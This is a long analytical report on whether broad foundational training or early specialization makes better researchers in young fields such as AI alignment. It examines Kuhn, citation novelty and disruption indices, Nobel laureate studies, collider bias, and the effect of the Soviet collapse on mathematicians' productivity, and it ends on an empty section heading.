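# Broad foundational training or early specialization: which produces better researchers in young fields

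## What is being compared, and why it is hard to test

A new scientific field has few textbooks, few degree programs and no settled methods, so nobody can tell a newcomer exactly how to prepare. Some people choose foundational training, which means substantial study or research in established disciplines before they work on the new field's own problems. Others choose early specialization, which means starting on those problems without first completing research training elsewhere. Students who wanted to work in molecular biology or computer science in those fields' early decades faced some form of this choice, and people who want to work on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, face it now.

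A mathematics graduate in December 2026 could start a doctorate in mathematics or apply to MATS, a nonprofit that runs twelve-week research fellowships in Berkeley and London. The median person who finished a mathematics doctorate in 2024 was 29 and had spent 5.8 years in the program, according to *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles by sex*, a table from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. MATS accepts technical applicants with no machine-learning experience, pays fellows in its winter 2027 cohort $6,400 a month, and offers many of them an extension of six to twelve months. The winter deadline has passed, but applications for the summer cohort open on 17 December. Even with the longest extension, the graduate would spend about fifteen months at MATS, roughly a fifth of the time the doctorate takes.

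Comparing the two is harder than it looks, because they differ in several ways at once.

### Breadth, length and place of training

Training can differ in breadth, in length, and in whether it takes place inside the new field or outside it. People who argue about foundational training tend to conflate these, as if a long education in an old discipline must be broad.

For somebody heading into alignment, a physics doctorate is long training outside the field, but it is usually narrow, since most of the time goes into one specialized problem. The median time to a doctorate in the physical sciences in 2024 was 5.7 years from the start of the program, according to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. Length is also a poor guide to how much of physics a student has seen. Counted from the start of graduate school, a doctorate in the physical sciences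 took 5.9 years in 1974 and 6.0 in 2024, while the amount of physics to learn grew a great deal, so each student presumably covers a smaller share of it.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, had this kind of training. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he finished a physics doctorate in 1949 on an application of quantum mechanics to solids, then moved into the history of science, which was a young discipline at the time. The thesis probably did not give him breadth as a historian. A more likely source was the course he taught to humanities undergraduates, which used historical case studies and first required him to read old scientific texts closely.

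Other combinations are possible. A doctorate on an alignment topic is long, narrow, and inside the field. A joint degree in mathematics and philosophy is broad and outside it. A year spent rotating through several alignment teams would be short and fairly broad within the field.

Suppose physicists who move into alignment do better than people who went straight into it. The reason could be six years of research practice, the methods they brought from physics, or a habit of seeing problems differently from everyone around them. Breadth is one of the weaker explanations. Showing that breadth helps would require comparing broad and narrow training of the same length and in the same place, and hardly any evidence allows that comparison.

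This report uses one pair of terms for where people learned to do research and another for how they work afterwards. An entrant from another field trained to research level in one discipline and then moved to the new one, while a field-trained researcher did their first serious research training in the new field. A generalist spreads their research over several areas, and a specialist concentrates on one. A physicist who enters alignment and spends twenty years on a single question is both an entrant and a specialist.

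### What makes a field young

"Young" also combines several features. In the sense that matters for training, a young field has few textbooks or degree programs, no settled methods, and open problems that a newcomer can reach after little study. Such fields also tend to change quickly. A field can have some of these features without the others, and they do not all favor the same route.

Early specialization is favored when the research frontier, the edge of what is known, is close enough for a newcomer to reach quickly and start contributing. If a graduate can get to an unsolved problem after a few months of reading, six years in another discipline would greatly delay her first contribution. A fast pace of change could favor either approach. Specific knowledge goes out of date sooner, which is a reason to learn mathematics or statistics that will still be useful when the field has moved on.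 But the problems the graduate is preparing for may also be gone before she has finished preparing, which is a reason to specialize early.

In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) described how research proceeds without agreed standards, before a field has a paradigm. By a paradigm he meant an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the foundation for its further work. Before Newton, some schools thought light was particles coming off bodies, some thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others explained it partly by something the eye gave out. With no standard set of methods, each writer "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations." The study of electricity was in much the same state in the early eighteenth century, with nearly as many theories as important experimenters,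 until Franklin's theory explained almost all the known effects and gave the next generation a common starting point.

Nobody can sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones without some prior beliefs about theory and method. Kuhn thought that if the field itself did not supply these beliefs, they had to come from outside, whether from a philosophy, another science, or accident. This is a decent argument for foundational training, because an entrant from physics already has a tested idea of good evidence, though it may be the wrong idea for the new subject.

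The same chapter also contains an argument for narrowness. One school of electricians believed that electricity was a fluid, so they concentrated on conduction and explained attraction and repulsion badly. Their attempts to bottle the fluid led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, which Kuhn doubted a casual explorer would ever have found. Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the best argument for his theory. So committing early and strongly to one partial view can succeed in a field without standards, though this is the success of only one school, and the other schools were also committed to their views.

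Kuhn's cases also show that a field can easily have some features of youth without the others. Optics had no generally accepted theory from antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, so for some two thousand years it was immature but not new, and most of the time it was not moving fast. Biochemistry was new, but it formed by dividing and recombining specialties that were already mature, and Kuhn listed it as an exception to his pattern. A student entering a field like biochemistry can learn its standards in the parent disciplines, and perhaps cannot learn them anywhere else.

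In *The Response to Crisis*, a later chapter of the same book, Kuhn also wrote that the inventors of new paradigms had almost always been very young or very new to the field, a remark that people on either side of the debate could quote. The remark is of little use for choosing between training routes, because it groups people who have had little time to train in anything with people who may be forty and fully trained in something else. Kuhn was also writing about mature fields in crisis, where he thought newcomers benefited from being less committed to the old rules. That advantage is smaller in a field without agreed rules. In a footnote, he added that the claim about youth "badly needs systematic investigation."

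### Measuring productivity and originality

"Better researchers" also needs defining, since it can mean more productive or more original ones. Productivity is how much research someone produces and for how long, usually measured in papers and years in research. Papers are easy to count, but a trivial one counts as much as one that opens a subject. Originality is how far the work opens new directions. One sign of it is a new research agenda that others take up, but agendas are hard to count, so large studies mostly rely on citations.

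One approach is to look for unusual combinations of sources. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) took every pair of references within each of 17.9 million papers and recorded which two journals the pair came from. They then randomly shuffled the citation links, keeping each paper's number of citations and their spread over time, to estimate how often each pair of journals would appear by chance. They compared the real and shuffled frequencies using a z-score, which is positive for pairings more common than chance and negative for rarer ones. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a conventional pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

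Each paper therefore has a distribution of scores, and Uzzi and colleagues used two points on it. The median measures how conventional the paper's pairings of sources generally are, and the tenth percentile shows whether some of them are unusual. Papers with a conventional median and a negative score at the tenth percentile were the most likely to reach the top 5% by citations within eight years, at 9.11%. The rate was 5.82% for conventional papers without unusual pairings, 5.33% for papers that had unusual pairings but were not very conventional, and 2.05% for papers with neither feature. The successful combination may come from several specialists working together rather than from one broadly trained person, since teams of three or more had unusual pairings in 49.7% of their papers, against 36.1% for single authors. The result therefore doesn't establish that researchers should train deeply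 in one discipline and a little in another.

The measure also depends on a more basic assumption, that creative ideas leave a trace in a paper's references. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) reports that hardly anyone had tested this. Differences between fields and journals can also distort the scores. An alternative described in *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) counts journal pairs that have never occurred before, but it still treats journals as stand-ins for ideas. This matters for comparing training routes because an entrant from physics will go on citing physics journals out of habit, and may look original for that reason alone. The effect is limited, since only 40.1% of journal pairs that crossed disciplines counted as unusual in the 1990s. Both methods will also barely register a young field whose work appears mostly outside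 journals.

The disruption index asks instead what later authors do with a paper. Funk and Owen-Smith introduced it in 2017, and Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, applied it to articles, patents and software on a large scale. If later authors cite a paper and ignore the work it built on, the paper counts as disruptive; if they cite it along with that earlier work, it counts as developing what was there. The formula is

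D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. D runs from −1 to +1. Suppose 6 later papers cite only the new paper, 2 cite it together with its references, and 12 cite only the references. Then D = (6 − 2) / 20 = 0.2, mildly disruptive.

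Suppose the new paper had one more reference, to a standard statistics handbook. Three of the 6 papers that cited only the new work also cite the handbook, as do 80 papers unrelated to the new work. F drops to 3, B rises to 5, R rises to 92, and D becomes −2/100, or −0.02. The score is now negative, although the paper's contribution hasn't changed. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found this effect across 47 million publications: the average score falls steeply as reference lists grow and turns negative at about eleven references. They also checked the index against work that experts had singled out. It ranks a randomly chosen Nobel-winning paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 73% of the time. For *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, the figure is about 26%, well below the 50% expected by chance. A variant that scores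 a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results reached 94% to 98% on all six lists they tried.

Some of the index's users disagree. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, report that small teams still score as more disruptive after they allow for the length of reference lists, and they argue that such work can need a decade or more to show its effect. For young fields, that delay is almost as serious a problem as the original criticism. Huang and Xie left out every paper from 2020 onward because those papers had not yet gathered enough citations. MATS counts more than 215 research publications, all from the last four years, so all of them would have been too recent to include. A field's early papers also have few predecessors to cite, and short reference lists raise the standard score. So it is risky to compare disruption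 scores between a new field and an old one, and somewhat safer to compare people who publish in the same field in the same years.

### Who takes which route

Even with perfect measures, the people on the two routes would differ before any training began, so a difference in their later work could reflect who was admitted rather than what the training did (a selection effect). MATS gives applicants a twenty-minute reasoning test. Applicants to its empirical research track who pass the first stage are also assessed on research taste and technical skill, including a three-to-five-hour coding test, and mentors then rank the people they want, often after interviews. Someone who gets through all that would quite likely have done well in a doctorate. Doctoral programs also select their students, and the official figures on doctorates cover only the people who finished.

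Researchers who change fields are self-selected. A researcher who makes a pivot (a move to a topic far from their earlier work) gives up contacts and part of their reputation for an uncertain return. Those willing to do so may be unusually confident, or they may have been doing badly in their old field. This self-selection could make entrants look better or worse than if they had been chosen at random, and it is hard to know in advance which.

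Research on scientists who move shows the difficulty. In *Recombinant Innovation, Novel Ideas, and the Start of Nobel Prize-Winning Work*, Ham, Quistorff and Weinberg (2025) start from the idea that a new place exposes top scientists to new combinations of ideas. Laureates who relocated more often began their prize-winning work up to two years earlier, according to PsyPost's *Scientists who relocate more often start Nobel research*. The economists adjusted for the quality of colleagues and for early career advantages, but acknowledged that more ambitious scientists might simply move more. They reply that all their subjects were exceptional, which reduces that concern but creates another problem, because the data include nobody who moved and achieved little.

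### Why founders settle nothing

The most popular evidence for foundational training is probably the biographies of people who founded new fields. Hoch, in *Migration and the Generation of New Scientific Ideas*, describes new specialties growing out of older, previously separate pieces of knowledge, often after scientists have moved between institutions or countries. The historian Horace Judson, quoted in Public Health Post, counted five distinct disciplines that molecular biology drew on. Even if accurate, these histories cannot show that outside training is better, because nobody can train in a field before it exists. The founders of every field therefore trained in something else, including in fields where outside training turned out to be a handicap.

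The distortion lasts well after a field's founding. Suppose that in a field's second decade, 200 of its researchers trained elsewhere and 50 trained in the field, and that 8% of each group does something important. That gives 16 successful researchers from the first group and 4 from the second. A historian who looks only at those 20 people will find that 80% of them trained elsewhere and may well credit that training, although the two routes did equally well. Comparing the routes requires the share of each group that succeeded, so the people who failed must be counted too.

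A fair test therefore compares entrants with field-trained researchers who work in the same field at the same time. Early arrivals get the easy problems, so a physicist who came in the first year cannot be fairly compared with a field-trained student who came in the fifteenth. The result also depends on whether careers are measured from entry into the new field or from the first degree. Measuring from entry leaves out the years entrants spent on earlier training, whereas measuring from the first degree puts them about six years behind. A laboratory choosing between two applicants who are both ready to work can reasonably measure from entry. The mathematics graduate has to measure from her first degree, because she is deciding whether to spend those six years training elsewhere first.

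Nobody randomly assigns graduates to a doctorate or a fellowship. The closest substitutes are natural experiments, in which a rule, a war or a political collapse sends similar people down different paths for reasons that have little to do with their talent.

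## Nobel laureates and the scientists just below them

Natural experiments are rare, but researchers can instead compare the most successful scientists with others who nearly matched them. This improves on biographies of founders because it has a comparison group, although everyone in that group succeeded too.

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons for science, sport, chess and music in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, published in *Science*. From 19 datasets covering 34,839 top performers, they concluded that the very best adults had mostly progressed slowly in their early years while practicing several disciplines. People who excelled when young had more often concentrated on one. This looks at first like strong evidence against early specialization. Three of the comparisons deal with how scientists' careers began or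 what those scientists did outside their own discipline.

| Laureates | Comparison group | What the data cover |
|---|---|---|
| 330 in physics and chemistry | 1,595 nominees | Citation rank over the 28 years before the prize or nomination |
| 45 German science laureates | 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award | Student scholarships, age at first full professorship, work in other disciplines and professions |
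| 510 science laureates | 2,900 members of the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences | Hobbies and occupations outside science |

In every comparison, the laureates were slower to gain recognition or had broader backgrounds. Their citations grew more slowly at first than the nominees' did. The German laureates were less likely than the national prizewinners to have held a scholarship as students, took longer to get a first full professorship, and had studied or worked in more disciplines. The 510 laureates had more interests outside science than the academy members did.

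Güllich and colleagues measure such differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Across all the domains they pooled, d runs from 0.39, for opera composers, to 0.58. In science, d is 0.58 for multidisciplinary practice and 0.41 for slow early progress. If scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.58 would put the average laureate above about 72% of the comparison group, and a d of 0.41 would put the average laureate above about 66%. These differences are moderate, and the groups overlap a great deal.

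### How slow the slow starts were

The figure of 0.41 is based on the German scholarships and professorships, which cover only 45 laureates. It does not include the citation evidence.

Gingras and Wallace (2008), in *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*, had collected the citation data to see whether citations could predict the prize. For each year they ranked the 500 most cited physicists and the 500 most cited chemists. They then averaged the ranks of winners and nominees by the number of years before the prize or nomination. Winners, whom they called "rising stars," climbed much faster than nominees. But more than about twelve years before the award, the winners ranked lower than the nominees, which is the slow start that Güllich and colleagues report.

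Gingras and Wallace offered an explanation unrelated to training. Winners leave the pool, but nominators can put forward unsuccessful candidates repeatedly, so the nominees in any year include many older people who have long been famous. James Franck and Gustav Hertz won the physics prize for 1925, and that year's unsuccessful nominees included Arnold Sommerfeld and Arthur Schuster, who had both been extremely well known for at least twenty years. Twenty years before the prize, Sommerfeld was a 36-year-old professor and Hertz was turning 18, so Hertz naturally had fewer citations. A comparison of early careers would have to align people by age or by years since the doctorate, and these curves are not aligned in either way.

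The two groups also come from different periods. The 330 winners run to 2007, while the 1,595 nominees stop in 1945 and include repeat nominees. The curves comparing winners with nominees cover only 1901 to 1945, so they leave out many of the 330. After 1970 the winners' steep rise disappears, because physics and chemistry had split into so many specialties that most winners ranked outside the top 500. The citation evidence therefore helps very little in comparing training routes.

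The German comparison is better, since age at first full professorship measures how quickly a career got going. But it may compare scientists from different generations. The national award is presumably the Leibniz Prize, first given in 1986, while Graf's book, the source of the comparison, covers 1945 to 2013. Some of the laureates probably started their careers decades before most of the prizewinners, under different rules for scholarships and appointments, and in some cases after a war had delayed them.

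Güllich and colleagues cite *Scientific elite revisited* (2020), among other studies, as evidence that many of the best performers were ahead of most of their peers early on. A laureate who started slowly compared with future winners of the national prize may well have been faster than everyone else in the graduating class.

### What counted as breadth

In the German study, Graf's record of "multidisciplinary practice" included study and work in other scientific disciplines as well as in professions outside science. In the comparison with academy members, the term meant other occupations and hobbies, such as music, painting and crafts.

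The hobbies strongly affect the result because Güllich and colleagues weighted each study by its sample size, and the academy comparison has 3,410 people while the German one has 352. If the weights are simply head counts, about nine-tenths of the 0.58 for science comes from interests outside science.

Those data come from *Arts Foster Scientific Success* (2008), by the physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein and colleagues. Marginal Revolution's *Top scientists are more artistic* (2015) gives the main ratios. Compared with the average scientist, members of the National Academy of Sciences were 1.7 times as likely to have an artistic or craft hobby, fellows of the Royal Society 1.9 times, and Nobel laureates 2.85 times. The laureates were about 1.7 times as likely as the academy members to have one.

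According to Inside Science's *To Win a Nobel Prize in Science … Make Art?* (2018), Root-Bernstein's group used biographies and obituaries for the honored scientists, and a 1936 survey of members of Sigma Xi, a scientific society, for ordinary scientists. Root-Bernstein warned against comparing data collected in such different ways and at different times. Comparing laureates with academy members is also a problem because people write much more about laureates, and a short obituary may leave out a hobby that a long biography would mention. The group also counted the hobbies of adults, so a chemist who took up watercolors at fifty, long after any training, counts as broad.

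Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein (2022), in *Polymathy Among Nobel Laureates as a Creative Strategy*, use a wider definition. They call people polymaths across domains if they had lasting interests in at least two of seven areas: crafts, performing arts, artistic writing, the humanities and social sciences, the sciences, nature activities, and sports. A physicist who sailed and played the cello would qualify. Among laureates in physics and in medicine, those with two or more such interests outnumbered those with one by two to one. The Root-Bernsteins also report that 84% of laureates in physiology or medicine combined several developed interests within their own professional domain, which is closer to a measure of broad training. But much of what they count describes how people worked once established, so it may show that laureates tend to be generalists in this report's sense without showing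 how researchers should start.

Root-Bernstein also took over a study that followed 38 scientists from 1958 to 1988 and included people who failed. Four eventually won Nobel Prizes, while some others published only a handful of papers. The less successful tended to treat hobbies as an escape from work, while the most successful used them as a source of ideas for it. The design is better, but the sample is very small. The study suggests that how scientists use their outside interests matters more than whether they have them. It doesn't show whether the successful scientists learned to work that way or had always done so.

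### Why variety might help

Güllich and colleagues offer three hypotheses, which they present as a starting point for further research.

The search-and-match hypothesis comes from labor economics. People don't know in advance which work will suit them, so those who try several disciplines are more likely to find a good fit, much as young workers can find better jobs by moving between employers. If this is right, the benefit comes from being able to choose among disciplines, and a few months in each might provide most of that benefit.

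According to the enhanced-learning-capital hypothesis, varied study makes people better at learning. They may recognize problems and combine methods more flexibly, adapt more easily to unfamiliar material, and learn which ways of studying suit them. The length of time spent in a second discipline could matter more under this hypothesis, because a student has to study it for a while before she starts to see problems as its practitioners do. Güllich and colleagues also point to hot streaks, runs of high-impact work that tend to follow a period of varied topics.

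The limited-risks hypothesis says that people who don't specialize early avoid risks such as burnout and getting stuck in a discipline they no longer enjoy. Some of the risks it lists, such as overuse injuries, belong to sport and music, but scientists do get stuck. On this account, breadth raises productivity by keeping more people in research long enough to succeed, whether or not it makes their research more original.

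The data on laureates cannot separate these explanations, but they count slightly against better matching. If most of the measured breadth is hobbies, matching explains it poorly, because painting does not help a physicist choose between physics and biology.

### How selection can reverse a correlation

By the end of December 2025, Michel Nivard had answered the article with a preprint, *Negative associations between early and adult performance arise from collider selection bias*. A collider is a variable that two others both influence, in this case membership of the elite, which may depend on both early and adult performance. If researchers study only people inside the elite, they can find a correlation between the two that does not exist outside it, or one with the opposite sign. As quoted in *Selektions bias*, a Danish blog post by Punditokraterne, Nivard argues that early and adult performance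 are positively correlated in the population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship.

The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of statistical fallacies* quotes an illustration from Alex Dimakis. Suppose actors succeed by being either very good-looking or very talented, and the two traits are unrelated in the general public. Among successful actors, the traits will be negatively correlated, because any who lack looks must have talent.

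The same thing can happen with research careers. Take 10,000 imaginary researchers, 1,000 of whom were stars early on.

| Adult achievement | Early stars | Others |
|---|---|---|
| World-class | 40 | 60 |
| Excellent | 160 | 540 |
| Neither | 800 | 8,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 |

In this population, early stars are about six times as likely as the others to become world-class (4% against 0.67%). The correlation between early stardom and adult achievement is +0.16, with world-class scored as 2, excellent as 1 and the rest as 0.

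Suppose an academy admits everyone who is world-class, all 160 of the excellent early stars, whose names its members have known for years, and only 60 of the 540 excellent others. Of its 200 early stars, 40 are world-class, or 20%. Of its 120 other members, 60 are world-class, or 50%. The correlation between early stardom and being world-class is −0.31 inside the academy. A psychologist who studied only the members might conclude that early success holds people back, when the correlation is negative because the academy kept out most of the people who started slowly and became excellent but not world-class.

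Breadth can appear beneficial in the same way. If people who study several subjects progress more slowly at first, then inside the academy broad training will look like an advantage, just as a slow start does.

Güllich and colleagues considered two statistical objections. One was restriction of range, meaning that top performers differ too little from each other for correlations to show up. The other was regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. They replied that neither would produce a negative association. But a collider can produce one, and they do not discuss colliders in the main text of their article.

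*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a later preprint, develops the objection with simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time. Selection alone could weaken or reverse a predictor's apparent effect, and could make a weak positive effect look the same as a weak negative one. The size of the distortion depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

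As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published a formal comment on the article. Gelman softened his criticism in a postscript. He accepted the descriptive results and thought it had been unfair to slam the paper for presenting them, but he still doubted that they revealed universal principles of achievement. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents and coaches, similarly accepts that young stars and adult stars are mostly different people but rejects the inference that specializing early causes anyone to plateau.

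Güllich and colleagues say that early stars remain far more likely than others to reach the top. They report that athletes who reached international junior championships were 49 times as likely as everyone else to reach senior ones, but give no equivalent figure for scientists. Most adult champions still come from the much larger group who were not junior stars, just as 60 of the 100 world-class researchers in the table come from the 9,000 others.

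This casts doubt on Güllich and colleagues' advice to elite programs that "early top performance is not a sensible selection criterion" for finding people with the potential to become world-class. A program with 1,000 places that took all the early stars in the table would train 40 future world-class researchers. If it filled its places at random from the others, it would train about 7 on average. Güllich and colleagues prefer to look for performance that is above average but not at the top, together with practice in several disciplines. That might work better, but they give no figures on how well it would identify future scientists.

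### Whether selection explains the results for scientists

The correlation in the example reversed only because the academy took early records into account. If it had admitted everyone who was excellent or better, it would have had 800 members. Twenty percent of its early stars would have been world-class, compared with 10% of the others, and the correlation would have been +0.13. Choosing people by adult achievement alone weakens the relationship here but does not change its direction. A commenter on The Common Reader, a newsletter that discussed the study, made much the same point, writing that researchers who start from elite adults and look backward are not conditioning on a collider.

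People nominate a physicist for the Nobel Prize because of a discovery, and are unlikely to care how many citations she had at thirty. Nivard's objection about selection therefore adds little to the case against the comparison with nominees, which fails because of its timing. Academies presumably don't ask whether a chemist paints, so in the comparison with academy members, the uneven biographies are a bigger worry than selection.

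The German award is more exposed to this problem. Its juries seem likely to favor people in mid-career, and if so, they will tend to pick those who rose fast. An excellent scientist who started slowly may then miss the award and be left out of the data, while a world-class slow starter can still win a Nobel Prize later. This is almost the same situation as the academy in the example, and it affects the only comparison that measured scientists' early careers reasonably well.

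Selection can also happen long before anyone awards a prize. Universities let go of many people who start slowly, and those who stay may have some other strength that made up for it. Another commenter on The Common Reader suggested, more pessimistically, that reaching the top late may take more talent than reaching it early. Comparisons of laureates with near-laureates would then show slow starters doing well even if a slow start had only ever been a handicap. The same applies to people who spent years in another discipline, because some never made up the lost time and left research, and none of these comparison groups includes them.

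### Old prizes and young fields

Most of these laureates worked in old fields. Nobel's will named physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine, all of which had textbooks and degrees when the first prizes were awarded in 1901. Nearly everyone in the data presumably completed the standard training of an established discipline, so the comparisons are between fully trained scientists with many other interests and those with fewer. None of them compares people who entered from another field with people trained in the field, or tests whether a newcomer should finish a doctorate elsewhere first.

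A slow start is also less of a disadvantage in an old field, where other people are less likely to solve a problem before a newcomer is ready to work on it.

Dorothy Hodgkin, whom the Root-Bernsteins present as a polymath, is one laureate who did work in a young field. Her parents taught her at their archaeological digs to record what she learned in words and drawings, and by eighteen she was illustrating their professional publications. That visual training served her well in X-ray crystallography, which was then new, and her work on biological molecules helped establish molecular biology. But her breadth came from childhood and did not delay her research, and she counts as a field-trained researcher because she did her doctorate in crystallography.

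Güllich and colleagues' recommendation is on a similar scale. They suggest that a gifted physics student also enroll in a program in computer science, ecology or philosophy, and that about two additional disciplines may be the right number. Of their hypotheses, search-and-match probably applies best to a young field, because a student can hardly know whether she will like a subject few universities teach until she tries it. A twelve-week fellowship is a quick way to find out. By that reasoning, she should try several fields briefly, including the new one, before committing six years to any of them.

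## Mathematics after the Soviet collapse: specialists and generalists when a field speeds up

Studies of laureates compare people who differed in many ways from the start. The collapse of the Soviet Union allows a cleaner comparison because it suddenly sped up some areas of mathematics much more than others. Western mathematicians had not expected this when they chose which areas to work in and how many.

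Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West for decades. The authorities inspected their foreign mail, restricted their travel and required special permission to publish abroad. The two communities came to focus on different topics, often because of who happened to be teaching. Andrey Kolmogorov, for example, built a school around probability in Moscow that had no American equivalent. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) counted papers from 1984 to 1989. Americans published about three times as many as the Soviets overall, but for every American paper there were 1.4 Soviet papers in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics.

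Regular contact between Soviet and American mathematicians began around 1990, and the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, told him that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

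### Why the pace of change should matter

Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used these events to test whether specialists or generalists do better. They predicted that the answer would depend on how fast an area was advancing.

They assume that new ideas are mostly combinations of existing ones. In a slow area few new results appear, so specialists gradually use up the promising combinations, and they may also get stuck in their habits. In a 1942 experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, people solved five problems by one method and then got problems that had a much simpler solution. None of those who got no warning found it, compared with over 60% of those Luchins had warned to be careful. A generalist can bring in a technique from another area, and because the slow area hardly moves, she loses little by spending time elsewhere.

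In a fast-moving area, new results keep arriving, and each can be combined with older results or other new ones. A specialist who reads a new theorem knows which open questions it might settle and can start on them at once. A generalist has several literatures to follow and will often see the opportunity later. Credit goes to whoever publishes first and tends to bring collaborators and attention, so generalists may end up worse off than if the area had stayed slow.

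### How they sorted the mathematicians

Teodoridis and colleagues took mathematicians outside the Soviet Union who had published at least four papers in theoretical mathematics from 1980 to 1989. They measured how widely each had worked across 33 subfields:

Diversification = 1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₃²)

where each s is the share of the person's papers in one subfield. Take two invented records of ten papers each. Anna published all ten in Fourier analysis, so her score is 1 − √1 = 0. Boris published four in Fourier analysis, three in operator theory and three in group theory, so his is 1 − √(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.42.

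Specialists are people who scored exactly 0, like Anna. Generalists are those in the top tenth, with scores above 0.290, like Boris. Most people in between were left out, though the results also held with a continuous measure. An even split between two subfields scores 0.293, just enough to make someone a generalist. This is modest breadth, since the two subfields can be neighboring branches of analysis.

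To decide which areas sped up, they used a ranking of subfields by how much the Soviets had contributed. Each paper scored one divided by its subfield's rank, so a paper in integral equations (ranked first) scored 1 and one in Fourier analysis (second) scored 0.5. They counted people whose average score was in the top tenth as working in fast areas. The ranking comes from *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016). It is open to some doubt, because *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), an earlier version of that paper, gave sequences and series as an example of a subfield where the Soviets were much less advanced, yet the 2016 ranking puts it fourth.

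The study followed its final sample of 6,358 mathematicians to 2000. Generalists had better records before the collapse, partly because anyone who publishes more has more chances to work in several areas. Teodoridis and colleagues therefore also compared 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists whose earlier records were similar.

### What happened after 1989

Their main measure of output counts each paper as one plus the citations it had received by 2014. They compared each person's output before and after the collapse, adjusting for the year, career age and past productivity. The table converts their estimates into index numbers for how each group's output changed relative to the change for generalists in slow areas, which is set at 100.

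| Group | Full sample | Matched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists in slow areas | 100 | 100 |
| Specialists in slow areas | 78 | 79 |
| Generalists in fast areas | 64 | 54 |
| Specialists in fast areas | 90 | 93 |

Specialists fell 22% behind generalists in slow areas but pulled about 42% ahead in fast ones, or 71% in the matched sample. The gaps opened only after the collapse. The pattern was similar for papers in the top 5% by citations, so the specialists in fast areas were not just producing more routine work.

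The study's best-known figure, 83%, compares specialists' relative gain in fast areas with their relative loss in slow ones (1.42 divided by 0.78 is roughly 1.83). In INSEAD Knowledge's *Creating, Fast and Slow*, a summary for general readers, Bikard describes it as specialists publishing 83% more papers than generalists. That is misleading because the figure includes citations and uses the slow areas as its baseline. Counting papers alone, specialists in fast areas gained about 27% on generalists in the same areas.

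Most of the gap between specialists and generalists in fast areas comes from generalists doing badly. Specialists there did 16% better than specialists in slow areas on the citation-weighted measure, but only 5% better on papers, which could easily be chance. Generalists in slow areas improved more than anyone else. So the results are stronger evidence that spreading out hurts researchers in a fast area than that specializing helps them.

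Teodoridis and colleagues also checked whether mathematicians changed whom they worked with. In the matched sample, generalists in fast areas ended up with about a third fewer collaborators than generalists in slow areas. They worked with specialists about as much as before but much less with other generalists. In slow areas, specialists worked less with each other and more with generalists. This fits the idea that people seek out the kind of colleague who is useful at their field's pace of change. The number of collaborators is weaker evidence than the change in partners, because people who publish more usually have more coauthors.

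### The Americans who lost out

Many mathematicians fared worse when the area they already worked in sped up. Borjas and Doran studied 29,392 American mathematicians and measured how closely each one's topics matched the Soviets'. They estimated that a mathematician with a perfect match would publish about 2.2 fewer papers from 1992 to 2008 than one with no overlap. The American average for those years was 6.8 papers. The quarter of Americans with the most overlap also produced about a fifth fewer papers in the top tenth by citations.

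This seems to contradict the finding that specialists in the affected areas held up well, probably in part because the studies include different people. At least half of the Americans in Borjas and Doran's study published three papers or fewer from 1978 to 1991, so they could not have met the other study's four-paper minimum. That minimum was a sensible way to tell specialists from beginners, but it excluded many of the people who were most affected. Perfect overlap raised the chance that a mathematician would stop publishing in a given year by about 50% across all ages, and roughly tripled it for those with less than ten years' experience.

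As research in these areas sped up, they also became more crowded. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, where the number of research posts hardly grew. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2012) report that established Americans moved away from the topics that received many émigrés, even though changing topic delayed their next paper, and that newcomers avoided those topics for two decades. A beginner who wants a career has reason to ask whether a field is moving fast because it has many open problems or because many people work in it.

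Competition for jobs cannot explain the whole pattern, because Teodoridis and colleagues also found it among mathematicians in Japan, where only seven of the émigrés settled. But Japanese mathematicians still had to compete with Soviet authors for journal space and readers. Borjas and Doran found larger losses in countries whose mathematicians published in more international journals, so some of the apparent effect of new ideas may still be due to competition.

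The émigrés themselves don't fit a simple case for specialists. Those who went to the United States had published in a median of 5.5 fields, against 2 for the Americans, and from 1992 to 2008 they published four times as many papers. Breadth may not have helped them, since very productive people tend to cover more fields anyway. But their records show that some people can work widely and still do extremely well in fast-moving areas, at least if they are exceptionally able and already know the new results.

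### Specialization in biomedicine

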